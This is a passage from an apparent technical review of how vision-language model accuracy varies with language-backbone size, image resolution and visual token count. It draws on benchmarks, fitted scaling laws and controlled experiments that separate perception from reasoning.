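The trend is clearer across a wider range of sizes. For *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) tested four sizes of Gemma 4, six of InternVL3.5 and five of Qwen3.5 on six tasks that researchers give to children aged 5 to 12. They ran every question at least ten times with the options in different orders. Accuracy rose with size along a roughly S-shaped curve, and the trend broadly held within families. The exception was mental rotation, which requires telling a rotated copy of a shape from a mirror image. Every size scored about 50%, which is chance, so none of these models has begun to acquire the ability, though larger ones might.

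Tan and colleagues also found that the wording of the prompt can change how larger and smaller models compare. On the vocabulary task, which requires matching a word to one of four pictures, Qwen 0.8B scored anywhere from 48.2% to 84.1% depending on the prompt. Detailed prompts that helped models of 4B and above often hurt smaller ones.

### Questions with a "not" in them

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) built *NegVQA* to test whether models notice a negation. They started from 9,018 multiple-choice questions in existing benchmarks and had GPT-4o insert a "not" wherever that made sense, which left 7,379. For example, "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?" They then kept the original right answer and one of the wrong ones, and swapped which counts as correct. In a manual check of 100 questions, 97 were sound. People scored 89%.

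A model that overlooks the "not" will pick the answer to the original question, which is now wrong. Suppose a model answers a share $p$ of the original questions correctly and takes in the negation on a share $r$ of them. Its expected score on the negated questions is then

$$s = rp + (1-r)(1-p)$$

If $r$ is below one half, a higher $p$ lowers the score $s$. With $r = 0.25$, improving $p$ from 0.8 to 0.9 reduces $s$ from 0.35 to 0.30. If the model then learns to notice most negations and $r$ rises to 0.75, $s$ rises to 0.70. Zhang and colleagues give essentially this explanation for what their abstract calls a U-shaped trend, saying that larger models first get better at the original questions and only later learn to handle negation.

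The scores by family support this only in part. Each has a margin of error of about one point.

| Family | Sizes | Original questions (%) | Negated questions (%) | Negated scores as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian | 8B, 13B, 34B | 83.8, 83.6, 87.4 | 55.7, 50.3, 59.9 | Fall, then rise |
| VILA1.5 | 3B, 8B, 13B, 40B | 76.1, 78.5, 79.6, 85.7 | 44.8, 56.2, 51.2, 70.5 | Rise, fall, rise |
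| LLaVA-1.5 | 7B, 13B | 73.3, 74.3 | 47.9, 40.3 | Fall |
| InstructBLIP | 7B, 13B | 55.3, 67.0 | 28.9, 35.2 | Rise |
| DeepSeek-VL | 1.3B, 7B | 75.0, 79.8 | 37.2, 41.9 | Rise |
| Molmo | 1B, 7B-O, 7B-D, 72B | 80.7, 81.3, 83.0, 87.5 | 32.2, 38.6, 55.3, 74.5 | Rise |
| Qwen2-VL | 2B, 7B, 72B | 85.4, 88.8, 92.2 | 53.4, 57.2, 72.7 | Rise |

Only Cambrian has a true U-shape. Four of the seven families improve with every increase in size, and the largest model is the best in every family except LLaVA-1.5. The U-shape is stated more strongly in the paper's abstract than in its text, where it is described as "a hint".

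The three falls are real, at 5.0 to 7.6 points, but the explanation doesn't fit them well. It requires the larger model to be better at the original questions, and Cambrian's 8B and 13B models are equally good at those. Solving the formula for $r$ suggests that the larger model takes in the negation less often: 50% of the time against 58% for the smaller model in Cambrian, 52% against 61% in VILA1.5, and 30% against 45% in LLaVA-1.5. The first two falls may be due to a change of language model, since Cambrian and VILA1.5 use Meta's Llama 3 at 8B and the older Vicuna at 13B. Molmo's two 7B models also have different language models, and they are 16.7 points apart on the negated questions. LLaVA-1.5 is the cleanest case of a larger model doing worse because it uses Vicuna at both sizes.

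The larger models answer the original questions about the same pictures as well as or better than the smaller models in their families, so these results don't show a loss of vision. A larger model can score lower than a smaller one on a visual benchmark because of how it reads the question.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students in a graduate AI course for questions that people find easy but that leading chatbots got wrong around October 2025. They kept 235 questions. About 43 pair a picture with a text answer, and the rest are text-only or ask for a generated image. Each model answered every question four times with reasoning switched on, and Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers. The table gives each model's score on the picture questions with its standard error.

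| Family | Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | E2B | 18.0 ± 4.7 |
| Gemma 4 | E4B | 22.7 ± 5.8 |
| Gemma 4 | 26B-A4B | 40.7 ± 6.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 30B-A3B | 25.0 ± 6.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 235B-A22B | 32.0 ± 6.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 35B-A3B | 47.1 ± 6.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 122B-A10B | 48.8 ± 6.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 397B-A17B | 48.3 ± 7.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | nano | 25.0 ± 6.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | mini | 45.3 ± 6.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | full | 58.1 ± 6.7 |

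The three Qwen3.5 models scored about the same, with 81, 84 and 83 correct answers out of 172 each, even though the largest has eleven times as many parameters as the smallest. The test is too short to rule out a gain or loss of more than ten percentage points from size. In four attempts at each of the 43 questions, the 35B-A3B solved 30 at least once, the 122B-A10B 27 and the 397B-A17B 25. The largest model's correct answers were therefore concentrated on fewer questions, but this difference is also within sampling error.

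Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 gain far more. The 26B-A4B leads the E2B by 22.7 points (2.7 standard errors), and its vision encoder is also larger. The full GPT-5.4 leads the nano version by 33.1 points (3.6 standard errors). OpenAI does not publish these models' sizes, but their names and prices suggest that nano is the smallest and the full model the largest.

The test may hide part of large models' advantage because it includes only questions that a leading chatbot answered incorrectly. This filter tends to remove questions that only large models can answer.

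Santelmo and colleagues also report that larger models score below smaller ones in some categories. For example, Qwen3.5 122B-A10B scores 10 to 14% below the 35B-A3B on several kinds of abstract reasoning. Some of the picture categories contain as few as six questions, where one question is worth 17 points, so reversals within categories are weak evidence about the effect of model size.

### Perception tests on which size helps

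Larger models follow the picture much more often when it contradicts what they learned in training. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), the share of answers that did so rose from 58% to 87% between InternVL2 8B and 26B, and from 75% to 96% between Qwen2-VL 7B and 72B. The larger models also reached the visual answer earlier in their layers. These results are the opposite of what the KidVis explanation predicts, at least for this kind of conflict.

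Larger models also do better on two other tests. *Eye-Q* (2026) consists of picture puzzles that hint at a word or phrase. Qwen3-VL improves from 8B to 32B to 235B-A22B on the English puzzles under all four versions of the prompt, although even the largest model is far from solving them all. *ColorBench* (2025) tests colour perception and reasoning about colour. Scores rise with size within each family, and the correlation between total model size and score across models is 0.76, though *ColorBench* describes the effect of size as much weaker than usual.

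*AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) is a more demanding test of material recognition. Models see rendered objects with different shapes and lighting, and must pick the candidate with the same material as a reference object. This can be difficult because a polished sphere and a bumpy blob can look quite different even when they are made of the same metal. The test has 3,000 trials across five tasks, and each model answered every trial seven times. The table gives percentage accuracy on the three matching tasks with a single correct answer.

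| Family | Sizes | Two candidates | Two candidates, extra context images | Three candidates, extra context images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 12B, 31B | 63.4, 75.7 | 66.9, 65.4 | 50.1, 54.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 8B, 32B | 65.2, 72.2 | 57.4, 64.4 | 40.1, 48.5 |
| InternVL3.5 | 8B, 38B | 56.8, 61.8 | 62.0, 57.7 | 38.8, 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7B, 32B | 55.0, 60.9 | 50.0, 53.3 | 35.6, 37.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7B, 34B | 49.9, 49.9 | 49.5, 50.0 | 33.3, 33.6 |
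| Humans | | 80.2 | 77.3 | 63.7 |

Across the five tasks and five families, the larger model scores higher in 19 of 25 comparisons, ties in one and scores lower in five. LLaVA-1.6 is at chance on the matching tasks at both sizes, so those scores don't show whether size helps a model that can do them. It also has the largest drop from the smaller model to the larger, from 47.4% to 24.5% on judging whether two objects share a material.

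Both reversals in the table occur when the researchers add context images. If the five tasks have equal numbers of trials, the standard error of a gap between two sizes is just under 3 points. InternVL3.5's 4.3-point reversal is then about 1.5 standard errors, and Gemma 4's 1.5-point reversal is negligible. The larger Gemma model's drop is harder to dismiss as noise. The 31B lost 10.3 points with the extra images while the 12B gained 3.5, which erased the 31B's 12.3-point lead. Qwen3-VL 32B led the 8B by 7 points both with and without the extra images.

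## Fitted laws of error against model size and image detail

Most of the tests above show every model its pictures at a single resolution, so they can't separate what a larger language backbone adds from what a sharper picture would add. Zhao and colleagues varied both and fitted the results with what they call the Separable Law, which is the 2022 text law with visual tokens in place of training tokens:

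$$L(N,R) = e_{\infty} + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{R^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the share of questions a model gets wrong, $N$ is the number of parameters in its language backbone, and $R$ is the number of visual tokens the backbone receives. The middle term is the error that a larger backbone can remove, the last term is the error that more image detail can remove, and $e_{\infty}$ is the error that neither can remove. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly the two terms shrink.

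Because the terms add, a larger backbone lowers the error by the same number of percentage points on a blurred picture as on a sharp one. For Qwen3-VL on HR-Bench, a set of 800 questions about small details in very large pictures, the fitted floor is 0.1%. At 6.6 billion parameters and 1,135 visual tokens, the middle of the study's range, the backbone term is 3.6 points and the token term 34.3, so the expected error is 38.0%. Doubling the backbone would lower the error by 1.5 points, and doubling the tokens would lower it by 3.6, as much as even an unlimited backbone could.

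### The data and the fit

The measurements come from 26 dense models in five series: Qwen2.5-VL (3B to 72B), Qwen3-VL (2B to 32B), and InternVL2.5, InternVL3 and InternVL3.5 (1B to 38B each). The models answered questions from HR-Bench, V\*, TreeBench (405 questions about small objects in cluttered photographs) and MME-RealWorld (1,782 questions about pictures that include charts, street scenes and satellite images). Zhao and colleagues resized every picture to six sizes, with the longer side between 224 and 2,048 pixels, and added a 4,096-pixel size for HR-Bench. Each model was therefore tested on 25 combinations of benchmark and picture size, for a total of 650 settings and about 537,000 answers. The prompt asked for a single letter, as in the Saxena study.

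They fitted the five constants separately for each of the 20 pairs of model series and benchmark. The fitted curves account for about 90% of the variation in error across the 650 settings ($R^2 = 0.898$). This slightly overstates how good the fits are, because they use 100 constants in all and much of the variation comes from shrinking the images. The fits are weakest for InternVL on V\*, where $R^2$ is between 0.51 and 0.59.

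The law's fitted errors typically differ from the measured errors by 4.1 points. The law is therefore too imprecise to pick up Qwen3-VL's 3.5-point fall on BLINK between the 8B and the 30B-A3B, one of the larger whole-benchmark reversals. It is also less accurate outside the range of sizes it was fitted to. When Zhao and colleagues left out one backbone size and predicted its error from the others, the prediction was typically off by 4.5 points for sizes in the middle of a series and 7.4 points for the smallest or largest.

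### A rival in which the terms multiply

An earlier law has a different form. Li, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Optimal VLMs Need Fewer Visual Tokens and More Parameters*, used

$$L(N,T) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} \cdot \frac{B}{T^{\beta}} + D$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens the backbone processes and $D$ is the floor. Here the two factors multiply, so adding visual tokens shrinks the error that a larger backbone could still remove.

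Li and colleagues trained their own models with the same vision encoder and training data, which makes their comparison of sizes cleaner than one between released models. The language backbones were Qwen-1.5 models of 0.5B, 1.8B, 4B, 7B and 14B parameters. A compression module reduced the 576 visual tokens per picture to as few as one. They averaged the error over nine benchmarks, including MMMU, ScienceQA and MathVista. A law fitted to the four smaller backbones predicted the 14B model's error to within 2%.

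On Zhao and colleagues' 650 settings, the multiplying form fitted worse than the adding form. Its squared error was 53.2% higher when all 20 groups shared the same exponents. When each group had its own, the error was 15.2% higher, and the adding form fitted better in 19 of the 20 groups. Adding a product term to the Separable Law cut the squared error by only 3.1% and required 21 more constants.

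The multiplicative form may still be right for the data it came from. Li and colleagues kept the image resolution fixed and trained a new model for each token count, while Zhao and colleagues gave already trained models images of different sizes. Li and colleagues never fitted an additive form to their own results, so nobody has compared the two forms on that data.

### How much a larger backbone removes

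Doubling the backbone's parameter count multiplies its term in the fitted error law by $2^{-\alpha}$, so halving that term takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many parameters. The median $\alpha$ is 0.59 for the Qwen models, which means about 3.2 times as many parameters, and 0.19 for InternVL, which means about 38 times as many.

The exponent describes only how fast the term shrinks, and the term is much larger for InternVL, so the exponents alone don't show that size helps the Qwen models far more. The table gives the calculation for HR-Bench, the only benchmark on which every fitted exponent stayed inside the range that Zhao and colleagues searched.

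| Series | $\alpha$ | Growth that halves the backbone term | Backbone term at 6.6B (points) | Error removed by doubling from 6.6B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 0.149 | 105 times | 30.8 | 3.0 |
| InternVL3 | 0.183 | 44 times | 26.2 | 3.1 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.145 | 119 times | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.462 | 4.5 times | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.756 | 2.5 times | 3.6 | 1.5 |

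A doubling removes at least twice as much error from the InternVL models, despite their smaller exponents.

The growth factors are also very uncertain. When Zhao and colleagues refitted the law on 500 random resamples of the pictures, InternVL3.5's $\alpha$ on HR-Bench ranged from 0.112 to 0.585, so halving the term could take anything from 3 to almost 500 times the parameters. The floor ranged from 0.1% to 26%. A slow decline towards zero can't be distinguished from a fast decline towards a high floor with these data, because the two look much the same between 1B and 38B. The problem is worse for the Qwen series, which have only four sizes each.

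Three Qwen fits hit the upper limit of the search range, which allowed exponents from 0.05 to 10. Qwen2.5-VL reached $\alpha = 10$ on MME-RealWorld and V\*, and Qwen3-VL reached it on MME-RealWorld. With that exponent, each doubling of the parameter count cuts the backbone term about a thousandfold, and the term is already below a thousandth of a point at 6.6 billion parameters. The fitted curves are therefore flat from roughly 7B upwards, as far as 72B for Qwen2.5-VL. The Qwen median of 0.59 excludes these three fits. Including them raises it to 0.78, which wrongly suggests that error keeps falling faster with size, because the increase comes from the fits where error stopped falling at the smallest sizes.

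### Visual tokens against parameters

The two families differ much more in $\beta$, the exponent for visual tokens. All eight Qwen fits give a moderate value, with a median of 0.17, at which halving the token term takes about 59 times as many tokens. Nine of the twelve InternVL fits stopped at the upper limit of 10, and the other three gave values between 3.9 and 4.9.

This happens because the two families turn pictures into tokens differently. Qwen's token count grows with the picture's size, so raising the longer side from 224 to 2,048 pixels multiplied the average number of tokens by 34 to 88, depending on the model series and benchmark. InternVL cuts a picture into at most 12 tiles, choosing the number mainly by the picture's shape, and enlarges small pictures to fill them. For 70% of questions, the same change in pixels left the number of tiles unchanged. The InternVL models therefore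 received much more detail in almost the same number of tokens, and the fit could match the improvement only by giving each extra token an enormous effect.

Zhao and colleagues confirmed this in two ways. First, they replaced the token count with a measure of how many real pixels reach the model. On V\*, this raised $R^2$ from 0.515 to 0.963 for InternVL3.5 but lowered it from 0.959 to 0.914 for Qwen3-VL. Second, they tested InternVL3.5 8B on the original V\* pictures and on copies shrunk to 224 pixels and enlarged again, using the same token counts for both. Going from the fewest to the most tokens raised accuracy by 30.4 points on the originals and by 6.8 points on the degraded copies, so more tokens help mainly when the picture contains detail to encode.

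Image detail can matter more than model size on such questions. Qwen3-VL 8B gained 42.4 points on V\* when its image token limit rose from 64 to 16,384. By the Qwen team's own scores, the 235B-A22B model beats the 2B model by 16.8 points on the same benchmark. The comparison is rough, since 64 tokens is far fewer than the model would normally use.

The computation needed to read a prompt is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a fixed amount of computation can go to a larger model or to more tokens. The better choice depends on the task. In Li and colleagues' average over nine benchmarks, doubling the size of the backbone cut the removable error by about 5%, and doubling the number of tokens cut it by 1%. They concluded that such tasks are best handled with the largest backbone the available computation allows and very few visual tokens, sometimes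 only one. On two tests of reading text in images, more tokens helped more, cutting the removable error by about 3%, compared with about 2% for a larger backbone.

Zhao and colleagues' benchmarks use questions about high-resolution pictures, and the advice there is to add tokens first for Qwen and to enlarge the backbone first for InternVL. They also tested simple rules on 2,379 choices among settings that they had left out of the fit. Choosing the largest backbone within budget with the fewest tokens gave an error 7.2 points above that of the best available option on average. The average gap was 4.1 points when choosing the most tokens with the smallest backbone, and 0.8 points when choosing by the fitted law.

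### Questions that stay wrong

Average error can fall while some questions never improve. To find such questions, Zhao and colleagues followed each question through all the settings of each model series and sorted the resulting 19,890 trajectories by average accuracy.

| Average accuracy across settings | Share of trajectories | Average change in the probability of the right answer, from least to most computation |
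|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 20.0% | not reported |
| 20% to 90% | 49.4% | +0.239 |
| Below 20% | 30.7% | +0.014 |

Some questions in the bottom group do get correct answers at some settings, because the cut-off applies to average accuracy, although Zhao and colleagues describe the group as staying wrong at every size and token count they tested. A separate check on 15,830 trajectories gives more precise figures for the quarter of settings with the most computation, counting both backbone size and tokens. There, 85.3% of the bottom group's trajectories were still below 20% accuracy, and only 6.6% reached 50%.

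The average change in the bottom group is small partly because rises and falls offset each other. The probability that the model gave to the right answer rose by more than 0.05 in 32.1% of these trajectories and fell by more than 0.05 in 27.8%. In the remaining 40%, it changed by at most 0.05. The falls are not necessarily inverse scaling, because the high-computation settings differ from the low ones in image detail as well as model size.

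The bottom group averaged 8.6% accuracy at the highest computation. That is well below chance even for five-option questions, so the models must be consistently choosing particular wrong answers. The same thing happened with InternVL3.5 30B-A3B on Forensic Detection.

The group is also fairly stable, with about 18% of questions falling into it for all five model series. It is larger for reasoning questions (42.2%) than for perception questions (26.5%), and larger on TreeBench and MME-RealWorld (41.0% and 39.4%) than on HR-Bench and V\* (20.0% and 17.6%).

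### Floors by skill and scene

The fitted floors indicate, with less certainty, which kinds of question are responsible. GPT-4o-mini sorted 3,178 questions into six categories by the scene in the picture and six by the skill required. Zhao and colleagues then pooled all five series and fitted the law to the 33 combinations of scene and skill with enough data.

| Skill | Average floor (%) | Highest floor in any scene (%) |
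|---|---|---|
| Recognising attributes, such as colour | 43.2 | 54.0 |
| Counting | 25.0 | 54.0 |
| Reasoning about a scene | 22.8 | 78.0 |
| Spatial relations | 21.3 | 58.0 |
| Identifying objects | 4.4 | 18.0 |
| Reading text | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Skill accounts for 36.7% of the variation in these floors, and scene type accounts for 7.8%. Skill accounted for more than scene type in about 82% of the resampled fits, so this ordering is likely but not certain. The average floor for each scene type ranges from 4.1% for documents and charts to 27.2% for pictures of people and surveillance footage.

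Reasoning about aerial and satellite pictures has the highest floor, 78.0%. Without it, the average floor for scene reasoning would be about 9%. The fit for this combination has no backbone term, so a larger model brings no improvement on the fitted curve. Its token exponent is at the lower limit of 0.05, which makes the token term almost constant over the measured range and hard to tell from a floor. The exact figure of 78% therefore means little, although these questions are clearly very hard for the models.

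Other floors are just as sensitive. On MME-RealWorld, the fitted floor is 0.1% for InternVL2.5 and 46% for InternVL3.5. Taken literally, this means that with unlimited scaling InternVL2.5 would make almost no mistakes, while its successor would still miss nearly half the questions. At 6.6 billion parameters, however, the floor and backbone term together come to 52.8% for the older series and 46.8% for the newer one. The older series has a near-zero floor because its exponent is only 0.058. Halving its backbone term would take about 155,000 times as many parameters, so in practice that term acts as a floor too.

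Most of the fits that separate perception from reasoning have an error floor near zero. The median floor is 0.1% for both, but a minority of high floors raises the average to 7.3% for perception and 15.5% for reasoning.

### Whether wrong answer keys inflate the floors

Faulty answer keys limit measured accuracy, so they also raise the fitted error floor. Zhao and colleagues did not check the answer keys of their four benchmarks. Other work suggests that faulty keys do raise the floor, but not by enough to explain the highest floors.

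The best measurement comes from image classification. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) checked which of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which people have relabelled from scratch, classifiers get wrong. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, compared with 61% among the 1,892 photographs that all 66 classifiers missed. Those photographs are only 3.8% of the set, whereas Zhao and colleagues' bottom group is 30.7% of trajectories. The quarter of photographs that a single ordinary classifier missed is closer in size, and 28% of those had wrong labels.

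The rate of faulty questions in visual question answering is less clear. In *SAFIRE* (2026), a benchmark about fire and smoke, people found errors in 12.9% of the 2,800 multiple-choice questions they checked. Models scored 1.3 to 5.4 points higher on the corrected set than on the full benchmark, and their ranking stayed broadly the same. If Zhao and colleagues' benchmarks had the same error rate and every faulty question fell into the bottom group, faulty questions would make up 42% of that group, or 16% at an error rate of 5%.

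Wrong answer keys can raise a floor by no more than the share of questions they affect. A 13% rate of wrong keys could explain the whole average floor on perception questions, but not a floor of 43% or 78%, unless the wrong keys cluster in those categories. *MME-RealWorld* (2024) reports that at least two researchers cross-checked each of its annotations, yet the benchmark has one of the largest bottom groups. That counts somewhat against wrong keys as the main cause.

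Faulty answer keys might explain some of the trajectories in which the probability of the "right" answer fell, because a model should move away from a wrong answer as it improves. Reviewing the questions that every model fails would show how often this happens. *MMGist* (2026) does this for its own benchmark, flagging any question that all 12 of its test models got wrong.

### Why the law cannot show a reversal

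Like the text law, the Separable Law can represent flat scaling but not inverse scaling. The fitting procedure requires $A$ to be zero or positive and $\alpha$ to be positive, so the fitted error cannot rise with model size, even if the measured error does.

Fitting the law to Qwen3-VL's Jigsaw scores on BLINK would hide a reversal. The dense models' error rates are 35.3% at 2B, 16.0% at 4B, 28.7% at 8B and 38.0% at 32B. The best-fitting curve that never rises with model size is 35.3% at 2B and then stays at 27.6%, the average of the other three. The law can come very close to this curve with a large $\alpha$. It would then overestimate the 4B model's error by 11.6 points and underestimate the 32B model's by 10.4 points, making the reversal look like flat scaling with noisy data.

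The three Qwen fits with $\alpha = 10$ have this shape, a drop at the smallest size followed by a flat line. The underlying scores may be truly flat, or they may have become slightly worse with size. Determining which would require the individual scores, not just the published constants.

The law cannot fit scores that both rise and fall with model size, whatever its constants. This matters most for narrow tasks, because the family's scores follow that pattern in most of the subtasks where Saxena and colleagues found a reversal. It does little harm for whole benchmarks, where scores mostly rise. Zhao and colleagues' fits also leave out the mixture-of-experts models, which are involved in many of the strongest reversals.

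### Opposite changes in video models

Gains and losses also cancel when a model's size is fixed and only its visual input grows. In *Stable Curves, Unstable Items*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five video models of 7B to 8B parameters, varying the number and resolution of the frames. They counted gains and losses as FlipNorm and FlipInv do, but with frames in place of parameters.

Qwen2.5-VL 7B's accuracy on 786 questions about short videos rises from 65.9% with 16 frames to 76.5% with 128, then appears to level off, falling 0.6 points with 256. Going from 128 to 256 frames turned 23 right answers wrong and 18 wrong answers right, a total of 5.2% of the questions.

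Across four sets of multiple-choice questions, four of the models answered between 12.5% and 25.5% of questions correctly with less input but incorrectly with more. The lowest level of input was the question text with no video, so some of these correct answers were lucky guesses that changed when the model was given video. Picking the best level separately for each question would add 8.8 to 18.9 points, but doing so requires knowing the correct answers, and part of that gain is also luck.

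Sun and colleagues also tested 64 frames chosen at random instead of evenly spaced. Accuracy hardly changed (74.05% against 73.92%), but 19 wrong answers became right and 18 right answers became wrong. Changing which frames the model saw altered almost as many answers as doubling their number from 128 to 256. Random decoding wasn't the cause, because a rerun on identical input reproduced every answer. Borderline questions like these probably also explain some of the flips between models of different sizes.

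More frames don't help every model family equally. In *DataVista* (2026), a test on videos that present data, increasing the input from 50 to 100 frames raised Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy by 2.6 points and lowered InternVL3.5 38B's by 0.6 points.

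## Experiments that change only the language model or only the vision encoder

Zhao and colleagues fitted their curves to released models, which rarely differ only in the size of the language backbone. Even the Gemma 3 models, which share one frozen encoder, were trained on different amounts of data. More than a quarter of the reversals that Saxena and colleagues counted are between models with different encoders. When the larger model does better or worse, one can't tell from the released weights which difference was responsible.

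Researchers can isolate the effect of one component by training a model for each version of it while keeping the data, the training steps and every other component fixed. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* that in most such studies, the components have already been trained on different data with different amounts of computation. A 4B language model therefore rarely differs from a 1.7B one only in size. The *Zamba2-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a family that uses one type of encoder and one training recipe across its sizes, yet the 2.7B model still scores slightly lower on average than the 1.2B model.

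### Shrinking the language backbone

Endo and Yeung-Levy (2025), in *Downscaling Intelligence*, trained four models with Qwen3 language backbones of 8B, 4B, 1.7B and 0.6B parameters. Each model started from the same SigLIP vision encoder, connected to the backbone by a two-layer network. All four were trained on the same data, about a million examples covering every task in the evaluation. The last training stages adjusted all the parameters, so the four encoders may have ended up slightly different.

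On most tasks, scores were only modestly lower with the 0.6B backbone than with the 8B. The largest drops were 48% on grounding, which requires locating a named object in the picture, and 38% on NIGHTS, which asks which of two images looks more like a third. Scores fell much less on ScienceQA and on GQA, a set of general questions about photographs.

Endo and Yeung-Levy then ran the 8B model without the images to see how much each task depends on vision. The tasks where a smaller backbone lowered performance most were mostly those where removing the images did too. ImageNet classification was the exception, since it is impossible without the images but the 0.6B model did very well on it. They suggest this is because recognising the main object is easy and ImageNet made up a large part of the training data. Some of the overall pattern is arithmetic, because a model that can answer most of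 a task's questions without the images can't lose much accuracy from weaker vision.

Their published scores on multiple-choice versions of the tasks show where the losses occur for the two smallest models.

| Test | 0.6B backbone | 1.7B backbone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR-VQA (book covers) | 41.1 | 73.4 | 32.3 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 71.3 | 83.4 | 12.1 |
| ScienceQA | 67.9 | 76.2 | 8.3 |
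| VQAv2 (general questions) | 71.2 | 77.8 | 6.6 |
| GQA (general questions) | 69.5 | 74.3 | 4.8 |
| VizWiz (photographs taken by blind people) | 74.5 | 75.8 | 1.3 |
| Average of the six | 65.9 | 76.8 | 10.9 |
| MMStar (not in the training data) | 37.2 | 40.9 | 3.7 |

The two text-reading tests gain the most. ScienceQA gains more than VQAv2 or GQA, so the rule that knowledge questions hardly depend on the backbone holds only loosely at these sizes.

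### Separating perception from reasoning

A small model could fail a visual question because it misread the picture or because it reasoned badly from what it extracted. To tell these causes apart, Endo and Yeung-Levy split the work between two models. A vision-language model takes the picture and writes a description, and a text-only Qwen3 model answers the question from that description.

In one example, the question is how many objects remain after removing all tiny shiny balls and all purple objects. The first model gets an instruction to describe the scene, paying attention to the number of objects, tiny shiny balls and purple objects. It describes ten objects, including one tiny shiny ball and one purple object, and the second model answers eight. Qwen3-8B wrote these instructions in advance for every set-up, so they did not depend on how well a small model understood the question.

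Each of the two models can then shrink on its own. The poster by Endo and Yeung-Levy gives the average losses in accuracy, which in percentage points are:

| Model shrunk from 8B to 0.6B | Loss on tasks from the training mix | Loss on MMStar |
|---|---|---|
| The one that describes the picture | 15 | 7 |
| The one that answers from the description | 11 | 6 |

Shrinking the describing model hurt performance at least as much as shrinking the answering model did, even on MMStar's logical reasoning questions. The exception was mathematics, where shrinking the describing model had little effect.

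This setup measures perception and description together, since the same backbone interprets the visual tokens and writes the text. A 0.6B model that recognizes a detail but leaves it out of the description scores as if it had missed it. In one failure, a picture shows three people playing guitars, but the model describes the third as playing "an instrument", so the answering model counts two. On the six tasks in the table above, the 1.7B model averaged 76.8% when it answered directly, but 69.4% when it only described the picture and a 4B model answered.

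The result on OCR-VQA was the opposite. The 0.6B model scored 41.1% when it answered directly, but 71.8% when a 4B model answered from the 0.6B model's descriptions. The 0.6B model must therefore have read most of the book covers correctly, and much of its 32-point deficit against the 1.7B model came from errors it made after reading them.

### Whether perception depends on size

Qiao, Duan and colleagues (2024) introduced the two-model method in *Prism* and reached a different conclusion. They had ChatGPT answer MMStar questions using image descriptions written by many released models, and found that the perception of open-source models stayed relatively consistent regardless of the size of their language model. They therefore recommended pairing a small model that describes the image with a large one that answers the question.

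Most of the numbers in the two papers are compatible. The table shows how much MMStar accuracy changes when the describing model gets smaller and the answering model or models stay the same.

| Describing model | Sizes compared | Source | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endo and Yeung-Levy's own models | 8B to 1.7B | Endo and Yeung-Levy | −3.3 |
| InternVL2.5 | 8B to 2B | Endo and Yeung-Levy | −4.3 |
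| Gemma 3 | 12B to 4B | Endo and Yeung-Levy | −5.3 |
| PrismCaptioner, Qiao and colleagues' own model | 7B to 1.8B | Endo and Yeung-Levy | −3.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 34B to 7B | Qiao and colleagues | −3.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 13B to 7B | Qiao and colleagues | −1.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 13B to 7B | Qiao and colleagues | +1.1 |

Shrinking the backbone to between a third and a fifth of its size lowers scores by three to five points in every case. Halving it produces the two smallest changes, neither of which is distinguishable from zero with MMStar's 1,500 questions. Qiao and colleagues call the perception gap small because it is much narrower than the gap between the same models when they answer directly, while Endo and Yeung-Levy call it severe because it is as large as the loss from shrinking the reasoning model.

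So perception depends on the size of the language model, at least up to about 12B. There is little controlled evidence above that size. The 34B LLaVA-NeXT in the table uses a different language model (Yi) from the 7B (Vicuna), and its lead shrinks to 1.3 points against a 7B version built on Mistral. Gemma 3's gains on the damaged photographs of DistortBench nearly stopped after 12B, which is consistent with the benefit running out, but the models' training data also barely grew after that point.

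*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) reports more than 100 controlled experiments across five model scales. It concludes that language models learn separate perception and reasoning abilities from text, and that these scale differently. Reasoning ability grows steadily with model size and comes mainly from training on code, mathematics and academic text. Endo and Yeung-Levy cite the paper as evidence that the ability to read text and charts depends strongly on model size, which matches their own results on OCR-VQA and TextVQA.

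### Extract+Think

Endo and Yeung-Levy hypothesize that ordinary training teaches perception in too many forms, such as naming a colour, locating an object or reading a sign, and that a small backbone can learn only a limited number of such skills. They propose turning all of these into one skill, describing whatever visual information the question needs.

They took existing training questions with their answers, such as a question about which of two solutions is more concentrated, and had Qwen3-VL 8B rewrite each pair as a statement. The same model then described the picture in detail, with the statement in its prompt so that the description would cover the relevant facts. This produced 382,000 training examples. The 0.6B and 1.7B describing models trained first on 950,000 general captions and then on these examples. With an 8B answering model, the second step raised the 0.6B model's score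 from 77.6% to 82.8% on tasks from the training mix and from 40.4% to 44.0% on MMStar. The 1.7B model gained 4.1 and 4.6 points, respectively.

The full method, Extract+Think, also lets the answering model reason step by step. On tasks from the training mix, this helped the 1.7B and 4B answering models but made little difference at 0.6B or 8B. On MMStar, it helped at every size.

| System | Language model sizes | Visual training examples | Tasks from the training mix | MMStar |
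|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.6B | 1.0 million | 65.9 | 37.2 |
| Direct answer | 1.7B | 1.0 million | 76.8 | 40.9 |
| Extract+Think | 0.6B + 1.7B | 2.4 million | 80.3 | 46.6 |
| Extract+Think | 1.7B + 4B | 2.4 million | 85.3 | 52.6 |
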